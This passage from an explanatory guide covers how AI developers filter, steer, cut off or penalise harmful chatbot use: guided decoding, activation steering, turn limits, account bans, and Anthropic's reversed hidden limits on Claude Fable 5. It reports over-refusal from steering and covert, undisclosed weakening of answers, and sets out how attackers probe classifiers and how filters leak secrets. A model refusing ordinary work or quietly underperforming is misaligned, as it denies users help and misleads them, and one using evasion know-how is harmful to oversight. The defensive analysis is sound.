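With p = 0.95, the limit rises to 21 percent at a threshold of 0.8 and falls to 1.3 percent at a threshold of 0.2. The limit is not useful for prompts that nearly always produce harm. For example, it is 900 percent at p = 0.1 and c = 0.5.

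The calculation assumes that the system knows the true values. In practice it estimates them with a probe, and a probe that is too pessimistic would break the limit. Einbinder and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold on a separate set of safe replies until the rate of needless interventions falls to a target, α. In their experiments, the actual rate stayed close to the target. This helps evaluability, because the developer can state the error rate in advance and check it later. The stated rate holds only while new prompts resemble the ones in the test set.

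They compared the filter with three other forms of guided decoding, using three small open models and three standard sets of prompts. At a given level of safety, replies written with the filter stayed closer to what the unsteered model would have written, and were about as helpful as the other methods' replies or more helpful. In one comparison, the filter raised the share of harmless replies from 84 to 93.5 percent on one set of prompts, from 76 to 93.5 on another and from 86 to 92.5 on the third. The main competing method, which multiplies by exp(λV), reached 90.5, 79.5 and 88.5 percent.

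The filter made these gains with targets for needless interventions set at 45, 85 and 65 percent of safe replies. Some of those interventions may have changed only a word or two, but a filter that intervenes in most safe replies is not very selective. The rival method also ran at the weakest of the five strengths tested elsewhere in the study, which Einbinder and colleagues chose to make the two methods' constraints roughly equal. They also compared the methods over a range of strengths, and that comparison is better evidence for the filter.

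After filtering, between 6.5 and 7.5 percent of replies in each of the three sets were still harmful. That rate may be tolerable for rude language, but it would be far too high for instructions that could help someone build a weapon. The true rate could also be higher, because Llama 3.1 8B both labeled the probe's training data and judged the final replies.

### Changing activations at every step

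Activation steering works one stage earlier than guided decoding, before the model has computed any probabilities. The simplest version adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations h at one layer:

h_new = h + αd

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength. To find a direction for refusal, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless instructions, average the activations for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this direction to the model's activations makes it behave as if the current request were harmful.

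The direction may not closely match what the developer wants to prevent. Candussio and colleagues also tried steering in their Taboo experiment, pushing Gemma's activations away from the features most strongly associated with the forbidden words. Only 56 percent of the resulting descriptions obeyed the rules, compared with 34 percent without any rule, and masking did far better. The descriptions were also among the easiest to guess from. This version didn't tell the model which words to avoid, so the comparison with plain instructions isn't quite fair, but a developer who can name the forbidden words has little reason to use steering to avoid them.

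A system can add a steering direction at every step or only when a condition is met. Conditional activation steering (CAST) compares the prompt's activations with a learned pattern and steers the reply only if they match. This should leave replies to ordinary requests unchanged. But because CAST decides from the prompt alone, it can't start steering when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer, or stop when a suspicious one leads to a safe answer.

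### Steering only the tokens that look harmful

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision separately for every token. It first sorts the model's activations into 800 recurring patterns, then gives each pattern a harmfulness score based on how many of the training replies containing it were harmful.

Rare patterns could get extreme scores by chance, so the calculation adds ten imaginary replies to each pattern's count, with harm at the average rate. Suppose 20 percent of all training replies are harmful, and a pattern appears in 30 replies, of which 22 are harmful. Its adjusted rate is (22 + 2) / (30 + 10), or 60 percent. That is halfway between the average and 100 percent, so the pattern scores 0.5. A pattern with an average rate scores zero, and patterns with lower rates score below zero and count as benign.

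As the model generates text, TRACE matches each token's activations to the nearest pattern. If that pattern is benign, TRACE leaves the activations unchanged. If it is harmful, TRACE finds the most similar benign pattern and rotates the activations partway towards the difference between the two. The rotation is larger for patterns with higher scores. Rotating the activations keeps their size the same, which makes the strength of the edit easier to control.

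Garg and colleagues compared this with steering at every step, with CAST, and with a reminder to behave responsibly, placed before and after the user's request. They tested three open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on two sets of safety prompts. Attack success is the share of prompts that still drew harmful answers, out of those that had previously done so. The last column covers prompts the model had previously answered safely. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on one of the sets.

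| Method | Attack success | Refusals where the original reply was safe |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87 percent | 25 percent |
| Reminder in the prompt | 29 percent | 33 percent |
| Refusal direction at every step | 0 percent | 97 percent |
| CAST | 28 percent | 49 percent |
| TRACE | 31 percent | 25 percent |

Adding the refusal direction at every step reduced attack success to zero in all six combinations of model and prompts. It also made the models refuse 93 to 100 percent of the requests they had answered safely before. The reduction in attack success therefore means little, because refusing every request would also reduce it to zero.

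TRACE hardly changed the refusal rate in any of the six cases, raising it by at most 1.2 percentage points. Attack success with TRACE varied much more, from 6 percent for Qwen on the second set of prompts to 59 percent for Llama 3.1 on the first. The plain reminder also reached 59 percent for Llama on the first set, but with about five points more refusals. A developer should try such a reminder before building anything that edits activations.

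Refusals are also an incomplete measure of damage. Garg and colleagues ran a validation test on 200 originally safe replies. With the settings used for Qwen in the table, 11 of them passed a basic check of text quality before steering but failed it afterwards.

These figures allow a rough estimate for 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Compared with no steering, TRACE would prevent about 57 harmful answers and add about 60 needless refusals. If the validation result carried over, TRACE would also garble about 540 harmless answers, so users would lose far more answers to broken text than to refusals. CAST would prevent about three more harmful answers than TRACE and add about 2,400 refusals. Both estimates are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary chatbot, because the harmless prompts in these tests came from safety benchmarks and many resemble harmful ones.

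Stronger steering reduced attack success further but also did more damage to quality. For InternLM3, the third model, doubling the strength on the first set of prompts reduced attack success in validation from 37 to 5.5 percent, but the number of safe replies that failed the quality check rose from 26 to 53 out of 200. The text also became less predictable to the model, which suggests that the edits had made the text less like normal writing. Three of the six settings that Garg and colleagues finally used failed to meet one of the quality limits the team had set.

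They acknowledge that some of the drop in attack success may come from damaged text. Garbled answers don't help attackers, but a system that relies on them will also give them to innocent users it mistakes for attackers. The usual test, which uses a classifier to label replies as harmful or harmless, would count nonsense as a successful defense. Safety tests should therefore report both attack success and the quality of the remaining text.

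The TRACE results cover refusals and fluency but not whether steering makes a model worse at mathematics or programming. The tests in *When Do Model Internals Help?* showed that stronger steering does not always mean less harm. A developer has to measure how steering affects both harm and these abilities at the strength the product will use, and measure again whenever the model changes, because a direction found in one model's activations does not apply to another's.

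### What an auditor can learn from the record

A steered reply looks like any other, so how well steering can be evaluated depends on what the system records. A mask can log every token it blocked and that token's probability, and a value filter can log the values it rejected. Adding the same direction at every step leaves almost nothing to log, because the intervention is identical for every reply and its effect is spread through all of them.

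TRACE keeps a more informative record, storing the harmful pattern it found and the benign pattern it steered towards for each edit. Garg and colleagues then had a language model propose a name for each pattern based on examples. Among the edits with clear labels, the most common in Qwen's harmful replies steered from a pattern labelled as instructions for cyberattacks to one labelled as a refusal to provide information.

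TRACE is also less selective than its refusal rates suggest. It edited about 63 percent of the tokens in harmful replies and about 11 percent in safe ones. In a safe reply of 200 tokens, that is about 22 edits, most of which evidently did not change whether the model answered.

Only about half of the patterns with enough examples got a consistent name, and the named ones covered 46 percent of the tokens in the test replies. Of the 283 harmful replies that TRACE edited, only 79 contained an edit from a pattern clearly labelled harmful to one clearly labelled benign. A name describes what a pattern's examples have in common, but it doesn't prove that the pattern caused the harm or that the edit removed it. To establish that, an auditor would have to run the same prompt with and without the edit and compare the replies.

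The patterns did little for accuracy, since a version of TRACE's detector that read only the raw activations performed about as well as the full version. The main benefit of the patterns is that people can inspect them, and steering made generation only 3 percent slower. But the record stays with whoever runs the model, which is why undisclosed steering of the kind reported in Claude Fable 5 is so hard to detect from outside.

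## Ending the session or restricting the account

A filter that changes one word or blocks one answer still lets the user send more messages. That is usually right, since most people who trigger a filter have done nothing wrong. But some harm comes from a series of messages rather than any one of them, and some people keep trying until a forbidden answer gets through. In those cases, a developer may need to end the conversation or restrict the account.

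### When one answer is too small a unit

Harm can build over a conversation, as with the forty questions about a neighbour's movements. Ending the conversation after ten questions would leave the user with only a quarter of the answers.

Repeated attempts are another reason to act on a larger unit. In the retry example, each attack had a 4.5 percent chance of getting a harmful answer and an 86 percent chance of triggering a flag. If the system suspends the account at the third flag, the attacker has about a 14 percent chance of succeeding before then. With five accounts, that chance rises to 54 percent, so the rule works only if new accounts are hard to get. These figures assume independent attempts, and an attacker who learned from each block would do better.

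Sustained abuse of a chatbot may produce no harmful output. A user can insult it for hours and get only polite refusals, so an output filter has nothing to remove.

### Resets and turn limits

The mildest action on a session is to make the user restart with a clean context. When Anthropic requires a reset after a refusal, the developer can keep most of the conversation by removing only the turn that caused the refusal. The sample code in Anthropic's documentation instead empties the entire message list, so a developer who copied it could lose a forty-turn conversation because of one refusal.

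Agents need more care because a refusal can leave a job half done. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a refusal ends the turn and the session goes idle. The main stop reason can be the same as for a normal end of turn. A program that checks only that field could mistake an interrupted task for a finished one.

A reset removes text that might lead the model back towards the harm, but it also removes the evidence that a conversation-level detector needs. Someone who has asked thirty questions about a neighbour would start again in an empty conversation and still have the thirty answers. The system would have to keep some record outside the conversation to recognise the pattern.

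A turn limit makes every user start over after a fixed number of turns. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to 50 turns per day and five per conversation, after which the user had to start a new topic. Kevin Roose and other users had published long exchanges in which the chatbot wrote hostile or bizarre messages, and Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Within a week, it raised the limits to 60 turns per day and six per conversation.

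A turn limit needs no detector, so it can't miss a long conversation, and anyone can check that it works by counting turns. But it interrupts every long conversation, including harmless ones. Microsoft said most people found their answer within five turns, which made the interruptions tolerable for a search engine. They would be far too disruptive for today's agents, which may need dozens of turns to fix a bug.

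### Conversations that the model ends

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes a feature that lets these two models decide to end a chat. Anthropic introduced it in its consumer chat apps in August 2025. Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed and a productive exchange seems hopeless. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

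After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it. They can start another immediately, and their other conversations stay open. They can also edit and retry earlier messages in the ended chat, which creates a new branch. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them.

These generous terms make the feature a weak defence against someone seeking a forbidden answer, who can go back one message and reword the request. But Anthropic developed it mainly out of concern for its models' possible welfare. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic called a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, and treats the feature as an easy precaution.

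Claude also rarely uses the feature. A journalist at The Decoder tried to provoke Claude into ending a chat, but Claude kept responding. One attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Anthropic's expectation that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature.

Anthropic has since added a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" to its *Usage Policy*. The policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. It covers everyone who submits text to Claude, including developers and the users of products built on it, so it applies much more widely than the 2025 feature. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the account.

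Anthropic announced that the rule would apply only in extreme cases, and not to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. The word "sustained" also affects detection, because a detector that reads one message at a time can't tell a single outburst from hours of abuse.

### What a late flag can prevent

An agent can do a lot of harm before a detector flags it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that on ExploitBench, a benchmark of cyber-attack skills, the model's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after 27 turns on average.

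The 99 percent detection rate applies to whole episodes rather than harmful steps. The average also leaves the timing unclear, since nearly every flag could have come close to turn 27, or half could have come at turn 4 and half at turn 50.

Whether turn 27 is early enough depends on when the work becomes useful to an attacker. Suppose an agent finds a security flaw at turn 10 and would finish an exploit for it at turn 40. A flag at turn 27 would come in time to prevent the finished exploit but not the discovery of the flaw. A product can hold back streamed text until a check finishes, but an agent usually has to run one command before choosing the next. By turn 27, the commands from the first 26 turns have already taken effect.

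Tests of Fable 5 provide indirect evidence about the harm done before the flag. When its cybersecurity classifiers trigger, Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic (2026) found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while the same model without these safeguards scored far higher on tests of skills such as exploit development. The work Fable 5 did before the flags therefore seems to have added little to its scores. But scores that reward finished attacks would not capture how useful a half-finished attack is to a skilled person who could complete it alone. To measure this usefulness, an evaluator would have to mark the turn at which each episode became harmful, as Pramod and colleagues did in their tests of misuse monitors.

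The detection rate doesn't measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work. The results also come from an older version of the safeguards. Anthropic designed the later Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges but allow some searches for vulnerabilities.

### Restricting the account

A restriction on the account applies to every new session the user starts. Under its usage policy, Anthropic may warn users, or slow, limit, suspend or permanently end their access. The policy also forbids getting round a ban by opening another account, using an existing one or borrowing someone else's. That rule works only if the company can recognise the person behind the account.

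The company also needs a way to decide whom to restrict. Counting flags is appealing because it is easy to automate. For example, a system could suspend anyone who triggers three flags in 20 requests.

| Group | People | Share of requests flagged | People suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 86 percent | 10 |
| People with sensitive jobs, such as nurses asking about overdoses | 100 | 20 percent | 79 |
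| Everyone else | 9,890 | 1 percent | 10 |

The rule suspends every attacker, but about nine in ten of the people it suspends are innocent. Under Anthropic's policy, encountering a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, which is a sensible distinction. In this example, a company could have someone review the 99 accounts before suspending any, which would take far less work than reviewing every flag.

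Restricting an account may also be too broad if the account belongs to a business. If a hotel chain's guests all reach the chatbot through one account, suspending that account would punish every guest for the actions of one. Identifiers for individual end users, like those OpenAI recommends, let a company restrict only the person responsible.

Another approach is to restrict dangerous subjects for everyone and relax the limits for people who have proved who they are. Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it also offered a small number of vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards. The first partners were organisations that defend critical software.

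Verifying users helps when the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, such as a request for help growing a pathogen, which could be for a vaccine. But a verified user can still misuse access, and someone else can steal the account. Account checks also can't protect a model once someone has stolen its weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic concedes that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining the unrestricted model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing its weights.

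### When Reddit banned whole communities

Social media companies have restricted users for much longer than chatbot companies have. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied what happened after Reddit banned two communities in 2015 for breaking its harassment policy. One ridiculed fat people, and the other promoted violent racism.

They compared 25,558 members of these communities with users of similar forums whose accounts were about as old, as active and as popular. They measured hate speech with two lists for each banned community, one of the 100 words most typical of it and a shorter one of those that people used mainly as hate speech.

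| Banned community | Members who stopped posting on Reddit | Similar users who stopped | Fall in hate words, short list | Fall in hate words, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat-shaming | 21 percent | 10 percent | 91 percent | 82 percent |
| Racist | 19 percent | 16 percent | 81 percent | 59 percent |

Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured the falls among members who stayed on Reddit relative to changes among similar users, so a general decline in hate speech across the site can't explain them. Part of the fall was almost inevitable, because Reddit had removed the places where members used these words most. More interestingly, members didn't resume using them elsewhere on the site. Many became more active in other Reddit forums, but the researchers found no significant change in hate speech there, either by the newcomers or by the existing users. Members also created replacement communities,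 but these soon died out or Reddit banned them before they could grow.

Word lists can miss new slang, and the researchers couldn't track people who left Reddit. At least 1,536 usernames from the fat-shaming community also appeared on Voat, a rival site where people continued the same abuse. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban worked for Reddit but probably didn't make the internet as a whole less hateful.

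*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit communities to new sites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynist forum, in 2017. In 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Leaders of each group organised a move to a website of its own. The researchers compared more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move, excluding the 15 days on either side, when activity was erratic.

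After the move, daily posts fell from their previous averages by 55 percent for The_Donald and 73 percent for Incels, and fewer new people joined either group. The remaining members posted more on average, mainly because the most active people were the ones who moved. Among The_Donald users whom the researchers could match by username, the typical person posted a little over half as often as before.

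However, those matched users also became more hostile. Among those who wrote at least one toxic post both before and after the move, the share of posts that an automated classifier rated as toxic rose by about 32 percent. The Incels users showed no significant rise, but the researchers could match only 286 of them.

The overall effect depends on how these changes combine. If everyone in The_Donald had become 32 percent more toxic, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen to 0.45 × 1.32, or about 59 percent of its earlier level. That reduction doesn't settle whether the smaller, angrier group did less harm. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about their results, because nobody knows how closely the number or tone of posts tracks real-world harm. They also suggest that platforms planning to ban a community should do so early, before it has many members who could follow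 it elsewhere.

### Why a chatbot ban works differently

Reddit's bans took away an audience and a place where new members could find the group. Someone using a chatbot in private has neither. They lose the context when the session ends, but they can start another in seconds and paste in whatever they need from the old one.

Reddit could also find the replacement communities easily because they had to be public to attract members. A new chat is private, and it looks like any other unless the company links it to the old one through an account, a payment method or some other record. Linking sessions makes bans harder to evade but requires the company to keep more information about everybody.

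People who lose access can move to another company's chatbot or run an open model on their own computer, where no company can end the session. Researchers could count posts on The_Donald's new site, but not private requests to a model on a laptop. A chatbot company that sees fewer harmful requests after a wave of bans therefore can't tell from its own data whether people gave up or went elsewhere. A ban still helps if the alternatives are much less capable, and capability matters more for weapons research than for insults.

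The comparison with Reddit fits accounts better than sessions. A user may have years of saved conversations, a paid subscription and work that depends on one model, so the threat of losing the account can deter them. That threat will have little effect on an attacker who has just opened a free account.

### Matching the penalty to the evidence

*Content Moderation Remedies* (Goldman, 2021) lists dozens of penalties that online services have used besides deleting posts and accounts. A chatbot company can't usefully shame a user in public or remove a badge that makes their posts look trustworthy, because those penalties depend on an audience. Other penalties would transfer well. YouTube has frozen new uploads for seven days after a user's second warning, and a chatbot company could let someone read old conversations but not start new ones. A game company has made badly behaved players wait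 longer for a match, and a chatbot company could slow its chatbot's replies to users who misbehave.

Goldman argues that the penalty should depend on how serious the violation is and how sure the company is that it happened. A few kinds of content, such as child sexual abuse material, justify immediate removal. When a company only suspects a violation, a milder penalty does less damage if the suspicion is wrong and allows time for more facts to emerge. A chatbot company with weak evidence could ask for verification or limit one dangerous subject before considering a suspension.

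Choosing among penalties takes time, though. In Goldman's example, a reviewer who spends a minute on each case needs ten more seconds to choose from a menu, which adds over 15 percent to the workload. More choices also make two reviewers more likely to treat the same behaviour differently.

Goldman also considers a "pyramid of sanctions" from the regulation scholar John Braithwaite, who advises regulators to start with persuasion and escalate only when milder steps fail. Braithwaite would start this way even with a nuclear plant that was flouting its safety obligations. A chatbot company can decide separately how to handle an answer and the account that requested it. It can block a dangerous answer immediately and still start with a warning to the account, since the block has already prevented the harm from that answer. Showing someone a dangerous procedure and then sending a warning would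 be reckless.

Escalation works only on people who want to keep using the service. As Goldman points out, it fails against someone who plans to cause harm once and never return, or who can come back under a new identity. For the most dangerous subjects, a company therefore has to restrict access beforehand rather than rely on later penalties.

### Cutting off the wrong person

Wrongly suspending an account can do more harm than wrongly blocking one answer. The user can lose all their saved work and any job that depends on it, and they may not be able to ask the chatbot what went wrong.

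Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. In the same period, it received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3.3 percent of the appeals and 0.1 percent of the bans.

Neither figure is an error rate. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who won their appeals, about 47,000 bans would have been mistakes. The true number could be lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It could also be higher, because some innocent people don't appeal and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal. A company could get a better estimate by having reviewers check a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

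For a person in distress, losing a conversation may matter more than losing an account. Anthropic's usage policy forbids soliciting methods of suicide or self-harm, so someone thinking about suicide could break it with a single question. Withholding the method but keeping the conversation open protects them better than ending the session, which would leave them alone with the same thoughts.

Anthropic's exception for people at imminent risk reflects this concern, but it applies to chats that Claude itself chooses to end. A developer who also uses turn limits, forced resets or automatic suspensions needs to make the same exception for each. Someone could pretend to be at risk to keep a chat open, but this would gain them little if the system still blocked harmful answers.

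Keeping the conversation open helps only if the model responds well. Anthropic found in testing that the model behind Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions in its chat app, but those instructions don't automatically apply to products that other companies build on the API.

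## Deciding what to tell the user

For most interventions, the developer can choose how much to tell the user. People who lose an account find out the next time they log in, but they may never find out that a steering system has reworded an answer. A notice lets an honest user look elsewhere or report a mistake, but it also helps someone testing the filter find its limits.

### What a notice gives away

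These are four ways the hotel's assistant could handle the reply about the umbrella.

| What the guest sees | What an honest guest learns | What someone testing the filter learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Call Dana Reyes on {PHONE} before six" | There is a number, and the front desk may be able to help | Where the number stood in the draft |
| "This assistant can't give out staff phone numbers" | Which rule applies | The exchange set off that rule |
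| A label naming a different model | The answer may be weaker than usual | The request set off a classifier |
| "Call Dana Reyes through the front desk" | Nothing about the filter | Very little from a single reply |

The steered reply in the last row hides the intervention, but this doesn't harm the guest, because the reply is true and gets the umbrella back. Hiding a change does more harm when people would act differently if they knew about it. For example, a programmer who gets deliberately weakened advice may build on it instead of asking someone else.

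Anthropic returns a category and short explanation with a refusal, but these don't identify the words that set off the classifier, so an honest user may be puzzled. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Identifying the passage would let the user remove it, but it would also show an attacker what to reword.

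Leaving out the notice doesn't fully hide a block. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes work by Hackett and Garraghan, who distinguished guardrail blocks from the model's own refusals with an F1 of 0.98. They first profiled each system, then used status codes, response times and writing style to tell the two apart. Leaving out the notice therefore mainly keeps information from ordinary users, who have no reason to profile the system.

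### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced that classifiers would route some requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Distillation means training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request was rerouted.

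A fourth restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card. It covered "frontier LLM development", such as building the software that trains large models and designing chips for them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, steering its activations, or using a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

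Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy but not the individual cases. A developer who read page 13 of the system card would have known that the limits existed, but not whether they had affected a particular answer. Someone who read only the launch announcement would reasonably have assumed that any intervention would come with a notice.

Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that protests began within hours. Late the next day, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in the other three areas. The company apologised in a statement to Wired, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

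On June 11, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. According to the revised card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic says led to apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress. Anthropic had evidently struggled at first to weaken one skill without disrupting the model's reasoning.

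### Why Anthropic hid them

Anthropic's main argument for hiding the safeguard was that it would cause fewer false positives. With a visible safeguard, attackers can see whether each attempt triggered it and use that to improve the next one. To withstand this, a classifier has to flag many requests that merely resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this extra coverage a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A hidden safeguard gives attackers much less feedback, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly and release the model sooner.

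The company therefore warned that visible safeguards would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* includes this warning and some of the first replies.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* accepts that secrecy probably makes automated attacks harder, but asks why, in that case, Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. A commenter there argued that a well-funded rival would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, so the secrecy would mainly deceive ordinary users. Someone questioned this in a reply, because a rival that had never seen Fable 5's full ability would have nothing to compare the answers with. Neither offered evidence, and the safeguard didn't last long enough to provide much.

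### What developers objected to

Jonathon Ready develops a small travel app and has trained models for it. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Ready wrote that if Fable 5 gave bad advice about those models, Ready couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

A rough calculation shows how far such doubt could spread. Suppose machine-learning work makes up 3 percent of Fable 5's traffic, and the hidden limits affect 0.03 percent of all traffic, all of it machine-learning work. The limits would then affect 100 of every 10,000 machine-learning requests. If all 100 got bad answers, and the model ordinarily gave bad answers to 5 percent of the other 9,900, there would be 495 ordinary bad answers as well. About one bad answer in six would be deliberate, and developers wouldn't know which.

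Now suppose a visible safeguard flagged ten times as many requests. Opus 4.8 would answer 1,000 of the 10,000, so more people would lose access to the stronger model. But every user would know whether the safeguard had affected their answer.

Users can also report visible mistakes. The day after Fable 5's release, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. By the time the newsletter published *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the same question got a normal response. If Fable 5 had instead given a slightly worse explanation of protein, users would not have known to report it.

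Hidden limits also make independent testing harder. After Anthropic's announcement, one developer replied that testers could now separate answers by the model that wrote them. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0 percent. Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of trials, which probably explains much of the gap. Without a record of those switches, an outside tester might have concluded that Fable 5 itself was worse at programming.

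Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible classifiers, even frustrating ones. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why Anthropic didn't also use them for AI research, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". He suspected that the hidden limits had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety. He later praised Anthropic's quick reversal but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

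Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so telling users when it affected them would not answer their objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Some users would rather have a request blocked than visibly switched to another model. One complained that anyone who wanted an answer from Opus would have asked Opus, and that after a switch they had to stop the reply, choose Fable again and retry. Anthropic now lets users of its apps turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose to send it to a weaker model. Pausing seems a better default for long tasks, where a change of model partway through can affect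 all the later work.

The increase in false positives may have been temporary. By September 2026, Anthropic counted frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, though it gave no figures. It acknowledges in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can still set off the classifier.

Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Notes on Inference Integrity* that the hidden safeguards made the product behave differently from what Anthropic's published constitution for Claude promises. The constitution, which Anthropic left unchanged, instructs the model to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. A company could use the same methods to make a model less honest on one subject, or less helpful to one political party, without disclosing it. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions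 of this kind and to publish standards for the whole system rather than just the model. Outsiders would find such a pledge hard to check, but it would give employees a clear reason to speak out if the company broke it.

### Filters that reveal what they protect

A filter can leak protected data even if it never displays a notice, because its behaviour depends on that data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues showed this in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), using filters that stop a model from repeating its training data, like MemFree and the one in GitHub's Copilot. If such a filter catches every exact copy, any long passage the model writes can't have been in the training data. If the model persistently fails to write a passage it could easily produce without the filter, that passage was probably in the training data.

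Researchers tested Copilot on code added to a popular project at different times. The results changed sharply for code added after October 2021, which suggested that the training data ended then. This leak did little harm because the code was public, but the same kind of leak can expose secrets.

In another experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to a filter's list. The language models behind the filter had never seen the keys, but the researchers recovered about 90 percent of them by observing what the filter allowed, with an average of roughly 340,000 requests. The models were small and are now old, but the weakness was in the filter. Differential privacy during training wouldn't have prevented the leak, because such a filter uses the original data directly.

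Limiting the number of requests would make this kind of attack slow and conspicuous. A developer can sometimes avoid the leak entirely by making the filter's decision independent of the secret. If the hotel's filter masks only numbers on its staff list, every mask confirms that a number belongs to an employee. The hotel could instead mask every phone number except the published one for the front desk. This would reveal nothing about the list, but it would also hide the numbers of taxi firms and restaurants unless the hotel added those to the exceptions. A filter against memorised text can't avoid the leak this way, because its decisions must depend on which text is to be blocked.

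Filters that compare different users' requests have a similar problem. Debenedetti and colleagues examined a defence for image classifiers that stored all users' recent requests and rejected new ones that looked too similar, so an outsider could find out whether somebody else had submitted a particular image. In a test with 1,000 submitted images and 1,000 others, the outsider could correctly tell which were which every time.

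Keeping a separate history for each account prevents this leak, but an attacker can then spread requests over many accounts. A chatbot company that looks for patterns across accounts could instead send matches to its own reviewers, so that no user's answer visibly depends on what a stranger has asked.

### Charging for refused requests

If a company shows attackers when they have set off a classifier, it can at least charge them for the information. Anthropic charges for some early refusals, in categories with few false positives: biology, frontier AI development, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Early refusals about cybersecurity are free. All refusals count towards a customer's rate limit, the cap on how many requests it can send in a given time.

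The charge for a refused request depends on the length of the input. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at its release, so a refused request of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent, and 100,000 such requests would cost $1,000. That might discourage a hobbyist, but not a government or a rival AI company. A biologist whose conversation had grown to 200,000 tokens could pay up to $2 for a single mistaken refusal, as much as an attacker would pay for 200 refused 1,000-token requests.

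With automatic fallback, the biologist also pays for the second model's answer. Anthropic gives a credit to offset the cost of storing the conversation again for the new model, but the credit doesn't cover the refusal.

Because attacks are rare, most of the people charged for refusals may be innocent, even if the classifier has few false positives. A company should therefore estimate what share of its refusals are mistaken before charging for them. It could also refund customers who successfully appeal, though somebody would have to review the appeals.

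A company can give attackers less feedback by investigating suspicious use later. Anthropic does this offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. An attacker who loses access a day later can't easily tell which request was responsible. An innocent customer can't easily tell either, and needs an explanation and a way to appeal.

### The legal duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, such as social networks, which store information at their users' request. A service must explain any restriction it imposes because it considers something a user provided to be illegal or against its terms. This covers removing or demoting the content, stopping payments for it, and suspending the service or the user's account.

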